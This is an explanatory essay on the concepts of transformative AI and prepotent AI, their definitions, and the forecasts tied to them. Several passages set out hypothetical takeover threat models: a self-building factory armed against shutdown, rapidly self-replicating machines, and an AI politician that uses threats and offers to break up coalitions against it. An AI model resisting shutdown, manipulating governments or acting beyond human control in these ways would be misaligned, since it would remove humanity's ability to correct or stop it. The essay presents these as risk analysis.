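# Transformative AI and prepotent AI: two definitions and why the difference matters for AI risk

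## Where the terms transformative AI and prepotent AI come from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Prepotent AI has effects at least that large, and humanity cannot stop or reverse them once the technology is in use.

A door-to-door sales robot could be an example of the first. Suppose it sells solar panels so cheaply that nearly every roof ends up with them. Demand for fossil fuels collapses, countries depend less on each other for energy, and world politics rearranges itself. If people came to regret this, they could all stop answering the door, and the robot would be out of business. For the second kind, picture a small automated factory that builds more factories like itself, does its own research, mines its own raw materials, and in time has weapons to hold off anyone who tries to shut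 it down. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave both examples in a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. (One may doubt that solar panels on every roof would really match the industrial revolution. Critch was tentative about it himself.)

The difference matters because people may still be able to change course if a transformative technology turns out to harm them, but they have at best some influence over the direction of the change a prepotent one causes. Most of the safety of a prepotent technology therefore has to come from what its makers do before they deploy it.

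Holden Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to help a charitable funder decide what to support. Critch and David Krueger introduced "prepotent AI" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) to help researchers think about which technical work bears on human extinction.

### Measuring a machine against a person

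Powerful future AI had several names before 2016, and the common ones are based on a comparison with humans. The comparison is explicit in "human-level AI". "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in the Wikipedia definition that Karnofsky quoted, is the intelligence of a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. "Superintelligence", a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

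"High-level machine intelligence" has had at least two meanings. Karnofsky quoted a definition in which an AI system can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Critch and Krueger quote a much stricter definition from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone connect this way of thinking with the field's old ambition to build a machine with humanlike common sense, and with Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game", which evaluates a machine's behaviour against a human's. They found an exception in the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1965 anticipated machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation and discussed them in purely economic terms.

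How well an AI system matches human abilities is a poor guide to its effect on society. Karnofsky imagined a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did and still be unable to do most of what people do. Conversely, a machine that equalled a human at every task would change rather little if it were very expensive to run, which is presumably why the researchers' survey included "more cheaply" in its definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recommended "transformative AI" over the older terms because those terms are badly defined and don't necessarily pick out what matters most for society.

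### A funder's term

Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its first brief look at the subject, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), predates the term *transformative AI* and describes advanced AI by its abilities, as systems that could perform many or even all of the cognitive tasks humans perform.

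The change of yardstick on 6 May 2016 came from the way the organisation chose its causes. It judged them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, where importance meant how many people an issue affects and how deeply. Karnofsky also thought it productive to ask what the highest imaginable impact would be, even if it was unlikely. Asking this about American policy had turned up changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he asked whether anything in the field could compare with the most significant developments in history, by which he meant the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought there was a serious possibility that it could, which he did not think was true of most causes. The two revolutions therefore entered the definition as the top end of a funder's scale of importance, not as part of a theory of how AI would develop.

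Karnofsky put aside questions that made no difference to impact, such as whether a machine might be conscious, and deliberately made the category broad. One reason was that AI with a few superhuman skills could bring benefits and dangers that differ from those of superintelligence but still deserve attention. The other reason concerned forecasting. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10 percent or more. He said his view depended partly on there being many different paths to it, not all of which required copying most of what a human brain does. Because the broad category was easier to reach, he could also use surveys about harder milestones as a rough check. In a 2014 survey, the median respondent had given 2024 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10 percent chance of existing. Karnofsky had major reservations about that survey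 because he believed the respondents were mostly answering off the cuff.

Other writers soon adopted the term. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, used it to cover AGI, high-level machine intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence, as well as narrow systems with large enough effects. Meanwhile, consultants and officials were using "transforming" in its ordinary sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a Deloitte report on how AI "is transforming" finance and a 2018 White House statement that it was quickly transforming American life. These changes fall far short of an industrial revolution. The breadth that suited Karnofsky has therefore caused problems for later authors, who can't always tell how large a change a writer means.

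The term "transformative AI" is so broad that it creates a different problem for anyone interested in catastrophe, because it doesn't distinguish the kinds of AI that could cause a catastrophic accident from the solar-panel robot. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post that shares its main title with the 2015 investigation, Karnofsky expected progress in AI to have mostly positive consequences and then described the risks. People might misuse the technology. An accident might, at worst, leave a "highly intelligent, autonomous, unchecked system" pursuing a bad goal. Widespread automation might also worsen inequality and put people out of work. But he wrote that a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would count as transformative.

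### A term for research on extinction

Critch and Krueger, who was then at the Mila institute in Montreal, published ARCHES on 11 June 2020. They wrote it mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in human survival and wanted to know what technical problems it might raise. ARCHES considers how each of 29 research directions could reduce the risk of extinction, and what harm each could do as a side effect. Critch and Krueger say they are not trying to show that extinction from AI is likely. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said he did not want to divide readers by how likely they thought extinction was, and that someone who put the risk at 1 percent should find the document as usable as someone who put it at 30 percent.

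Critch was also unhappy with the field's vocabulary. Around 2015 and 2016, "AI safety" became an acceptable subject in computer science, and people who worried about extinction began to use the term as a euphemism for extinction risk. By 2020, Critch had often heard people claim that the navigation of self-driving cars was not really AI safety, even though car crashes are a safety problem. He noticed that earlier research agendas also avoided discussing extinction directly. A reader who found extinction from AI ridiculous could read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 agenda, without having to think about it.

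ARCHES needed a concept that focused on extinction and would remain useful if the technology changed. Terms that describe an AI's abilities did not fit, because Critch and Krueger held that AI could become a source of extinction risk without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. Critch also did not want people to put off the problem until superintelligence existed. He much preferred Karnofsky's term, transformative AI, which he praised as "impact oriented" because it concerns what a technology does to the world, regardless of any goal the technology may have. But the term was too broad. He and Krueger therefore kept the large impact, added the condition that humanity cannot stop it, and described the result, prepotent AI, as a subset of transformative AI.

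"Prepotent" is a rare English word meaning very powerful, or superior in force, influence or authority. Related words in other languages, such as the Spanish and Italian *prepotente*, mean arrogant or despotic. Critch and Krueger remarked that this foreign meaning was more specific than what they intended. A prepotent system in their sense need not be hostile or domineering. It could be a network of machines that looks after everybody's health and education and that nobody can turn off.

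### Turing and Wiener

ARCHES quotes two earlier writers who worried about machines that people cannot control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. He expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

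Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), also had Butler in mind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) based his argument mainly on the speed of machines. Machines already outdid people at some tasks without being more intelligent, and a human might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished. An off switch is of limited use in that situation, because whoever holds it has to know in time that something is going wrong. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles can be sound but the patient cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his limbs. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning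 that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He warned that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

Wiener is closer than Turing to Critch and Krueger. Turing expected machines to take over because they think better than we do, but Wiener's machines can escape control even when they are less intelligent than their owners. The bottle factory example lacks scale, since it ruins only one man. Wiener also considered a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war, and in that case he saw national survival at stake.

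### AI system, deployment and existential risk

Three ordinary-looking expressions have particular meanings in ARCHES, and both definitions depend on them.

By "AI system" Critch and Krueger mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and they may have different makers with different aims. A single self-driving car is an AI system, and so are all the self-driving cars in the world taken together, including rival brands. Critch also distinguishes a system from a technology by comparing a system to a strawberry, which one can count, and a technology to strawberry jam, which one can spread over everything. The distinction matters because a company may correctly find its one system harmless, and other people may then replicate it, modify it and use it in ways the company never considered. A danger might arise only from all these systems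 together. A prepotent AI system therefore need not be a single machine with one plan, and there may be no one person or company in charge of it.

"Deployment" means putting a technology into use, but Critch and Krueger also say that a prepotent AI deployment event occurs when a system already in use becomes prepotent. For example, software might run ordinary factories for years and then, after an upgrade, be able to build and defend new factories without human help. People may then have lost as much control as if someone had released a system that was prepotent from the start, which is why both cases have the same name.

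"Existential risk" means the risk of human extinction. Bostrom, who largely introduced the term, uses it more broadly for anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. His sense includes futures in which people survive under a permanent totalitarian regime, and futures with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Critch thinks such outcomes are worth preventing, but would class them as "societal-scale risk". He prefers the narrow sense because people disagree far more about what would be as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. In his experience, computer scientists also strongly dislike vagueness. The narrow sense also lets people ask whether AI led to human extinction without first settling whose values AI should serve.

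A drawback of the narrow definition is that a permanent tyranny would not count as an existential catastrophe, even if people agreed it would be worse than extinction. The definition is also not perfectly precise. Critch conceded that one could argue about whether humanity would still exist if everyone had become an upload, a mind that runs on a computer.

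## Transformative AI: definitions by effect on economy and society

Karnofsky defined transformative AI twice in his 2016 post. The rough definition asks only for a change at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

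- AI systems that could perform all the functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, if people eventually come to see that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or that earned over 50% of the world's wages, without human help and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
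- Technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it becomes the main driver of such a transition.

### Where Karnofsky's two definitions come apart

The phrase "without human help" describes what AI could do, and Karnofsky did not expect people to stop doing research. Scientists and AI systems might well make faster progress together. He stressed unaided research because it clearly distinguished the systems he had in mind from the AI of 2016.

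The year in the jobs description, 2016, also matters because people tend to move into work that machines can't do. AI might never pass a test based on whatever jobs exist at the time, even after it had taken over nearly all the paid work people did in 2016. Allowing wages to be counted instead makes the test a little easier. The better-paid half of the world's workers earn more than half of its wages, so AI could pass by doing well-paid work even if it still couldn't do most jobs.

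Karnofsky expected that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he said that neither strictly implies the other. Suppose a company builds AI that can do most jobs as cheaply as people do, and every government bans it. The AI meets the detailed definition, because the jobs description only requires an ability, but it fails the rough one because no transition occurs. Now suppose that AI makes human scientists so productive that their inventions change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, although the AI would be useless without the scientists. This AI meets the rough definition but none of the three descriptions in the detailed one.

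The detailed definition therefore mixes abilities and effects. This is untidy, but Karnofsky wanted the definition to help someone in the future judge whether transformative AI had arrived. He also used it for his own forecast.

AI can also qualify as transformative while being bad at most of what people do. One of Karnofsky's examples was a dramatic leap in surveillance. A government can record far more telephone calls than its officers have time to listen to, so the cost of labour limits how closely it can watch people. A system that could only interpret recordings would remove that limit. If governments everywhere used it to make organised opposition impossible, the change in political life might be as large as anything the industrial revolution caused, but the effect would be far smaller if it only made police work cheaper. Karnofsky said that whether such a system counted would depend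 on the details.

### The scale of the industrial revolution

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition imagined a smaller change than it describes. He partly blamed widespread talk of AI bringing a "4th industrial revolution". That phrase suggests a change like the second or third industrial revolution, and those were much smaller than the first.

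Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before there were records. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who draw on his earlier work, mention physical health, economic well-being, energy capture and technological empowerment among the measures whose course changed at that time. They also plotted world GDP and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. On their logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate would be a straight line, both lines become sharply steeper at the industrial revolution.

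This roughly settles how big a change Karnofsky and Muehlhauser meant, but total growth is a misleading way to make the comparison. According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Eighty years at that rate multiplies output by more than ten. World growth was much slower during the British industrial revolution, which historians date from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. Measured by total growth, an ordinary stretch of the twentieth century would count as a bigger change than the industrial revolution, and one could argue that computers had already brought about a comparable transition.

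Muehlhauser's chart suggests a different test, based on how sharply the trends changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the industrial revolution "a phase transition in economic history" after which the old parameters no longer held. On this reading, AI that only kept the economy growing at its usual pace for a long time would not be transformative.

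### Four variants from 2018 and 2019

Other writers soon changed the definition's wording. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, wrote of advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Because of the "or", a radical shift in who holds power would be enough even if nobody became richer. Dafoe gave no historical event as a comparison, so readers have to decide how large a radical change is. In 2019 he and Baobao Zhang restored the comparison to the industrial revolution. Their definition covers advanced AI systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound", and "long-term" allows for effects that come well after the systems do.

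The political scientist Michael Horowitz used the term in 2018 for AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition is based on what AI can do rather than its effects, and it covers a very wide range of abilities. It also excludes superintelligence, which in Karnofsky's view would probably be transformative.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and two co-authors, defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of economically useful work. They chose the 50% threshold themselves and noted that researchers in AI strategy had not agreed on one. Narrow systems count if together they do enough of the work. The definition is therefore compatible with Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems together provide what people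 usually imagine a single general system doing.

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors did not use the term "transformative AI" in their survey questions. They asked people at AI conferences what share of "human tasks" AI could feasibly do at the level of a typical human, meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. A task is smaller than a job, so AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. The questions were therefore about ability, although the definition is about replacement, and the two can differ greatly. In 2018 the median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks, even though people were, by the survey's definition, still paid to do all of them.

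### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the word "transformative" was being used for too many kinds of change, so they proposed three levels. They distinguish how broad a change is from how extreme it is. Nuclear weapons had an extreme effect on warfare and international relations, but a much smaller one on the rest of life. Electricity changed almost every part of life, but it did not, on its own, change the nature of civilisation as farming did, or alter long-run trends in measures of human well-being as the industrial revolution did.

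| Level | What changes | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society, often with a rise in productivity throughout the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, with radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that people had thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

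At every level the change must also be practically irreversible, which Karnofsky's wording does not require.

Only radically transformative AI matches the scale that Karnofsky had in mind. What Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call plain "transformative AI" has a much smaller effect, comparable to that of electricity, so it is easy to misread a forecast by confusing the two. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", and says it uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. But its definition requires changes that are broad and irreversible and only slightly extreme, so changes on the scale of those caused by electricity would qualify.

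The levels also differ in how much new technology they need. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI could be narrowly transformative, for example through surveillance or swarms of armed drones. They thought the electricity level could come from better automated decision-making and language models that people could talk to. Radically transformative AI would probably come from systems that could perform most economically relevant tasks, either as one general system or as many separate services.

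AI might not pass through these levels in order. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think radical change could come without a smaller change beforehand as a warning, which would require quite different preparation.

### Transformative AI as a rate of growth

Forecasters wanted a definition of transformative AI that they could measure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report in 2020 on when such AI might be developed. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she discussed the report and defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

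In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson describes his colleague Cotra's threshold as growth of about 20 to 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. He set his own threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30% a year.

These figures nearly agree. If output grows by a fraction g every year, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times as large as at the start. The doubling time is the T that makes this equal to 2:

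T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For growth of 3% a year, this gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. For 30% it gives 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years, and for 20% about 3.8 years. Cotra's doubling time of two and a half years corresponds to growth of 32% a year, slightly above the range that Davidson reports. Because growth compounds, a decade at 30% multiplies output by almost fourteen, an increase that would take about 89 years at 3%.

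There is a historical case for setting the threshold at a tenfold increase. Davidson points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. At those rates, the doubling time fell from roughly 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. Another tenfold increase would be a step of the same proportions, so the growth version is a fair attempt to quantify Karnofsky's comparison.

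Davidson also explains how AI could cause such a step. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop made growth accelerate. It broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI could substitute very effectively for human labour, including in research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and restart the loop.

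Davidson considered several serious objections, including that growth of 30% is far outside anything on record, that a few tasks nobody can automate might hold back the rest of the economy, and that new ideas may become harder to find. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

The growth version is also narrower than Karnofsky's. Davidson reasons that strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. This follows from Cotra's definition but not from Karnofsky's, because of his third description. If governments used AI surveillance to prevent political change worldwide while the economy grew at 1%, Karnofsky could reasonably call that a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, but Cotra's definition would exclude it.

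A forecaster also can't tell from a growth rate what kind of system to look for. Cotra acknowledged this, so her forecast was about a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, explains this as a single trained model whose many copies would together affect the world as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Her example of a sufficient model was a virtual worker that could do what human remote workers do, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She then estimated when someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She allowed that transformative AI might instead come first from a collection of specialised systems.

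### Economists and the human yardstick

Some economists have recently used the term for something much closer to human-level AI. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, held a conference on the economics of transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, from the conference volume, is about AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive capabilities across virtually all domains. The reasoning is that human intelligence has so far been the scarce factor that limits what an economy can produce, and that such systems would make intelligence abundant and easy to reproduce.

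In this definition, the industrial revolution illustrates how large the consequences might be, but is no longer part of the test for whether AI counts as transformative. This makes it possible to assess a system by its abilities before it has changed anything. But the definition loses much of the breadth that made Karnofsky want a new term. A system that could only interpret recordings would not count, even if it transformed political life by doing so. An economist and an AI forecaster who both expect transformative AI by some date may therefore be expecting different things.

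### Knowing when it has arrived

If a technology is defined by its effects, people can't tell whether it qualifies until the effects appear. Under Karnofsky's science description, that could take a very long time, because AI qualifies only if people ultimately credit the technology it developed with driving the transition. Historians still haven't settled which technology, if any, drove the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology, even the steam engine, brought about change on that scale by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, together with other social factors. AI could be easier to credit because, as they note, it is a method that leads to a whole cluster of technologies, but it could be harder if those technologies spread during political and economic changes that had other causes.

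Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, often raise productivity only after people have improved them and made other inventions to go with them. Convergence Analysis therefore separates the date on which someone develops transformative AI from the date on which it transforms society. The group thinks the gap could be short, and cites an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. That is stronger evidence that people will try a new AI product quickly than that they will reorganise their work around it as quickly.

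Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that this did not necessarily mean its full impact would have occurred by then, only that the impact might be more or less locked in. It is reasonable to care about lock-in, but someone checking the forecast in 2036 might have to make another forecast to judge whether it had happened.

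A common way to avoid the problem is to define transformative AI by what it could do to the world. In another interview about her report, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra spoke of AI systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration in growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly emphasise the potential for change at each of their levels. This kind of definition still covers AI in the hypothetical case where every government bans it, because the banned AI would still have the capability.

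The growth threshold also brings disagreements about economic growth into the definition. Two economists could agree on exactly which tasks a new AI system can perform and how much it costs to run, but disagree about whether it could cause 30% growth, because only one of them thinks the few remaining human tasks would hold the economy back. Further tests of the system alone would not settle their disagreement. The threshold is therefore much less precise for deciding what to do about an existing system than for judging past growth from economic statistics.

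Measures based on tasks are easier to check early, but writers choose very different ones. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests that AI would have revolutionised society once automation is nearly complete. Researchers at DeepMind thought that rapid social change might begin at a much lower threshold, with systems that perform at least as well as the median skilled adult. Convergence Analysis proposes the automation of "a large fraction of current tasks", without giving a number. Each of these is a guess about when an ability would lead to a large effect.

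Waiting for certainty is risky when the effects might be harmful. A government that relied on growth statistics would have to wait a year to see 30% annual growth, and by then the world economy would already be almost a third larger.

### Good, bad and reversible effects

Cotra said in the AXRP interview that Open Philanthropy wanted a term for what could be "really intensely good or intensely bad" about progress in AI. Such a term suits a funder deciding how much attention a subject deserves, but calling an AI system transformative leaves open whether it is desirable.

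Growth figures don't show who benefits. Gross world product could rise by 30% a year with the gains shared among everyone, or with nearly all of them going to a few owners. Measures of well-being are more informative because they show whether people's lives are getting better or worse. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of radically transformative AI requires only that these measures change radically, so AI that caused life expectancy to collapse would meet it.

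An AI system that killed everyone would presumably be transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition, since human extinction is a more significant transition than the industrial revolution. But it would not meet a definition based on observed growth unless economic growth had accelerated sharply first.

Whether people could undo the change is a separate question from whether they would want to. Karnofsky described the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", but he did not make permanence a condition for AI. A strict reader might say that a change people could easily undo is not comparable to the industrial revolution. Then Critch's solar-panel robot, which people could stop by not answering the door, would not be transformative, however much it changed the world in the meantime. Cotra's criterion of a tenfold acceleration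 does not depend on reversibility. The world economy could double every two and a half years whether people supervised it closely and could slow it down at any time, or nobody could slow it down at all.

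## Prepotent AI: its two conditions and its place inside transformative AI

The definition of prepotent AI is mainly about whether anybody could stop a transformation. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- The impact condition: the effects on the world would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
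- The unstoppability condition: no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

A transformation can be unstoppable even if people can change its form. Suppose automated machinery is covering the continents with factories, and people find a way to make it start with the deserts. The machinery still meets the unstoppability condition because the continents end up covered with factories anyway.

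Both conditions concern what a technology *would* do if deployed. A technology could therefore be prepotent before it has changed anything, and its makers could in principle recognise this before releasing it. Someone who relies on growth statistics to identify transformative AI could do so only after its release.

### The definition as a formula

Critch and Krueger give the definition only in words, but it is easy to write in symbols. Let S be the AI system and H humanity, and let I stand for the size of an impact on the habitat. P(t) is the set of all people alive at time t, and A(C, t) is the set of actions open to a group C at that time. Then S is prepotent at time t if both of these hold:

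I(S) ≥ I(H, t)

There is no C ⊆ P(t) and no a ∈ A(C, t) such that a stops or reverses the transformation from S.

The first line is less precise than it looks, because ARCHES gives no unit for I. One could measure it by the land people have cleared, the tonnes of material they have moved, the species they have wiped out or the change they have made to the air. An AI system might exceed humanity on one of these measures and fall far short on another, so the comparison is a matter of judgement, although it would be easy in extreme cases.

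The second line is simpler than it looks. A larger group can do anything that a smaller group within it can do, since the extra members can just stand aside. It is therefore enough to ask whether all of humanity, acting together, could stop S. If it couldn't, no smaller group could either. But a single person also counts as a group. If one engineer has an off switch that works, the system is not prepotent, even if everyone else on Earth is powerless. (People can disagree about which actions are really open to a group, and about what counts as stopping.)

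The time t matters because both thresholds can change while S stays the same. I(H, t) rises slowly as people keep changing the planet. A(C, t) can shrink quickly, for example if a war destroys the communications people would need to act together.

### A higher bar than Karnofsky's

Karnofsky required a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural *or* industrial revolution. One revolution is enough, and the word "comparable" allows AI to fall a little short even of that. The impact condition is stricter because it requires AI to transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has in total, including through both revolutions. The *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's account of ARCHES, also takes the condition to mean "the entire effect of humanity so far".

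The two definitions also concern different kinds of change. Karnofsky meant changes in the nature of civilisation, and Muehlhauser illustrated their scale with measures of human empowerment and well-being. Prepotent AI's impact condition concerns changes to the state of the habitat. Civilisation and habitat can change separately, though they often change together, as they did when coal-burning factories altered both the air and the working day.

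This is why Critch and Krueger say only that transformative AI "roughly corresponds" to their first condition. They then describe prepotent AI as transformative AI that humanity also cannot stop, but their definition doesn't quite imply this. Suppose AI causes a second industrial revolution, exactly as big as the first, and nobody can stop it. This AI is transformative and unstoppable, but it is not prepotent. Humanity's impact so far includes the first industrial revolution and much more, so the AI does not meet the impact condition.

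In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch explained the impact part of prepotence less strictly, comparing it to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and added that one might argue the internet is transformative too. On that looser reading the gap disappears. The looser reading probably also suits the purpose of the term better, since people would be just as unable to correct a mistake if an industrial revolution were unstoppable. But the published wording is strict, so two people could agree on everything an AI system would do and still disagree about whether it is prepotent.

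Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI on either reading. If an AI changed the Earth as much as humanity has, people would surely go through a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's detailed definition gives nearly the same result. A self-copying machine that overran the planet might not fit his first two descriptions, because it might be unable to do science or most jobs, but it would fit his third, which covers any AI-centred technology that drives a large enough transition.

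### Three abilities that could be enough

Critch and Krueger think it is probably possible, at least in principle, to build a prepotent system. Humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection, and it would be odd if that process had reached the physical limit of what anything can do to its surroundings. The argument doesn't show how difficult such a system would be to build, or how soon anyone might manage it.

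They describe three kinds of ability that might make an AI technology prepotent, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

The first is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new, independent research and engineering. This could lead to prepotence in two ways. The AI might design and build a different system that is prepotent, if the process that sets its priorities led it to do so. Or it might become prepotent itself by expanding its activities in the physical world until people could not contend with them. Critch and Krueger compare this to the position of other animals during the industrial expansion of humans. Bison, for example, could not stop a railway even if they all acted together. Critch's self-building factory has the same ability, and its weapons show how such a system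 could meet the unstoppability condition as well as the impact condition.

Replication speed works differently, because the machines don't need to invent anything once they exist. They only have to copy themselves and use up the Earth's resources faster than people can respond. Suppose a machine weighs one kilogram and makes one copy of itself every day, and every copy does the same. After 20 days there are about a thousand tonnes of machines, and after 30 days about a million tonnes. A government that took those ten days to agree on a response would face a problem a thousand times larger than the one it had met to discuss. (Real machines would run short of energy or materials at some point. What matters is whether that happens before they have done irreparable damage.)

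Critch and Krueger compare prepotent AI to a virus. A potent virus takes apart the cells of a large organism to get material for more copies of itself, and the organism may die as a side effect. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than its host, because it only has to solve the narrow problem of overwhelming or evading the immune system. For AI, the immune system corresponds to all the people and institutions that might notice the machines and do something about them.

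In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined machines that cover the Earth so fast that people suffocate from breathing them in, or from breathing their exhaust. He was unsure how easy they would be to build, since that might depend on nanotechnology. He found the self-building factory more plausible, but he did not hold this view strongly and knew people who thought the opposite.

The third ability, social acumen, is skill at manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, either suddenly or gradually. Critch's example is an AI system that wins public office by making convincing speeches, then negotiates agreements between countries until every government has some reason not to oppose it. Whenever people try to organise against it, it breaks up the coalition with threats and offers to some of the members, so people could not remove it even if everyone wanted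 it gone. The unstoppability condition assumes that people agree, so the example meets it only if people who agree but cannot coordinate also count as unable to act.

ARCHES uses the Holocaust as its historical comparison, attributing it in large part to one person's highly influential use of language during a time of geopolitical unrest. The example is good evidence that words can help cause destruction on an enormous scale, but weaker evidence that persuasion can make someone unstoppable, because other countries defeated the Nazi regime by force.

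### Why these abilities don't require superintelligence

A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would far outperform people at nearly everything. Each of the three abilities is only part of that. A system with great technological autonomy could be very bad at politics, and the AI politician would not need to know how to run a mine. Critch and Krueger therefore describe these abilities as "minimum viable existential risks".

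It is harder to show that prepotence needs no general intelligence at all. The virus example shows convincingly that replication doesn't require it. But a system that can outdo all the world's leading scientists and engineers in original research would have to reason well about a very wide range of things, and so, presumably, would one that can outmanoeuvre every government. Critch's factory might need less general intelligence if a few inventions were enough to keep it growing. Critch and Krueger say only that it is *conceivable* for AI without general intelligence to cause human extinction.

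These abilities also don't have to belong to an agent with goals. A virus spreads without wanting anything. A factory could follow a fixed rule to start another factory whenever there is enough steel in stock, and the effect on the landscape would be the same as if it had the goal of filling the land with factories. Many separate systems with different owners could also have one of these abilities only collectively, and they may have no single goal. Both conditions can still apply in these cases because neither mentions what the AI is trying to do.

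### Unsurvivable and extinctive AI

Prepotent AI contains a smaller category of its own. AI is unsurvivable if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger also mention an intermediate category, extinctive AI, for cases in which humanity dies out although it could have saved itself at every point along the way. With ⊂ meaning "is a part of", their full arrangement is:

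unsurvivable AI ⊂ extinctive AI ⊂ prepotent AI ⊂ transformative AI

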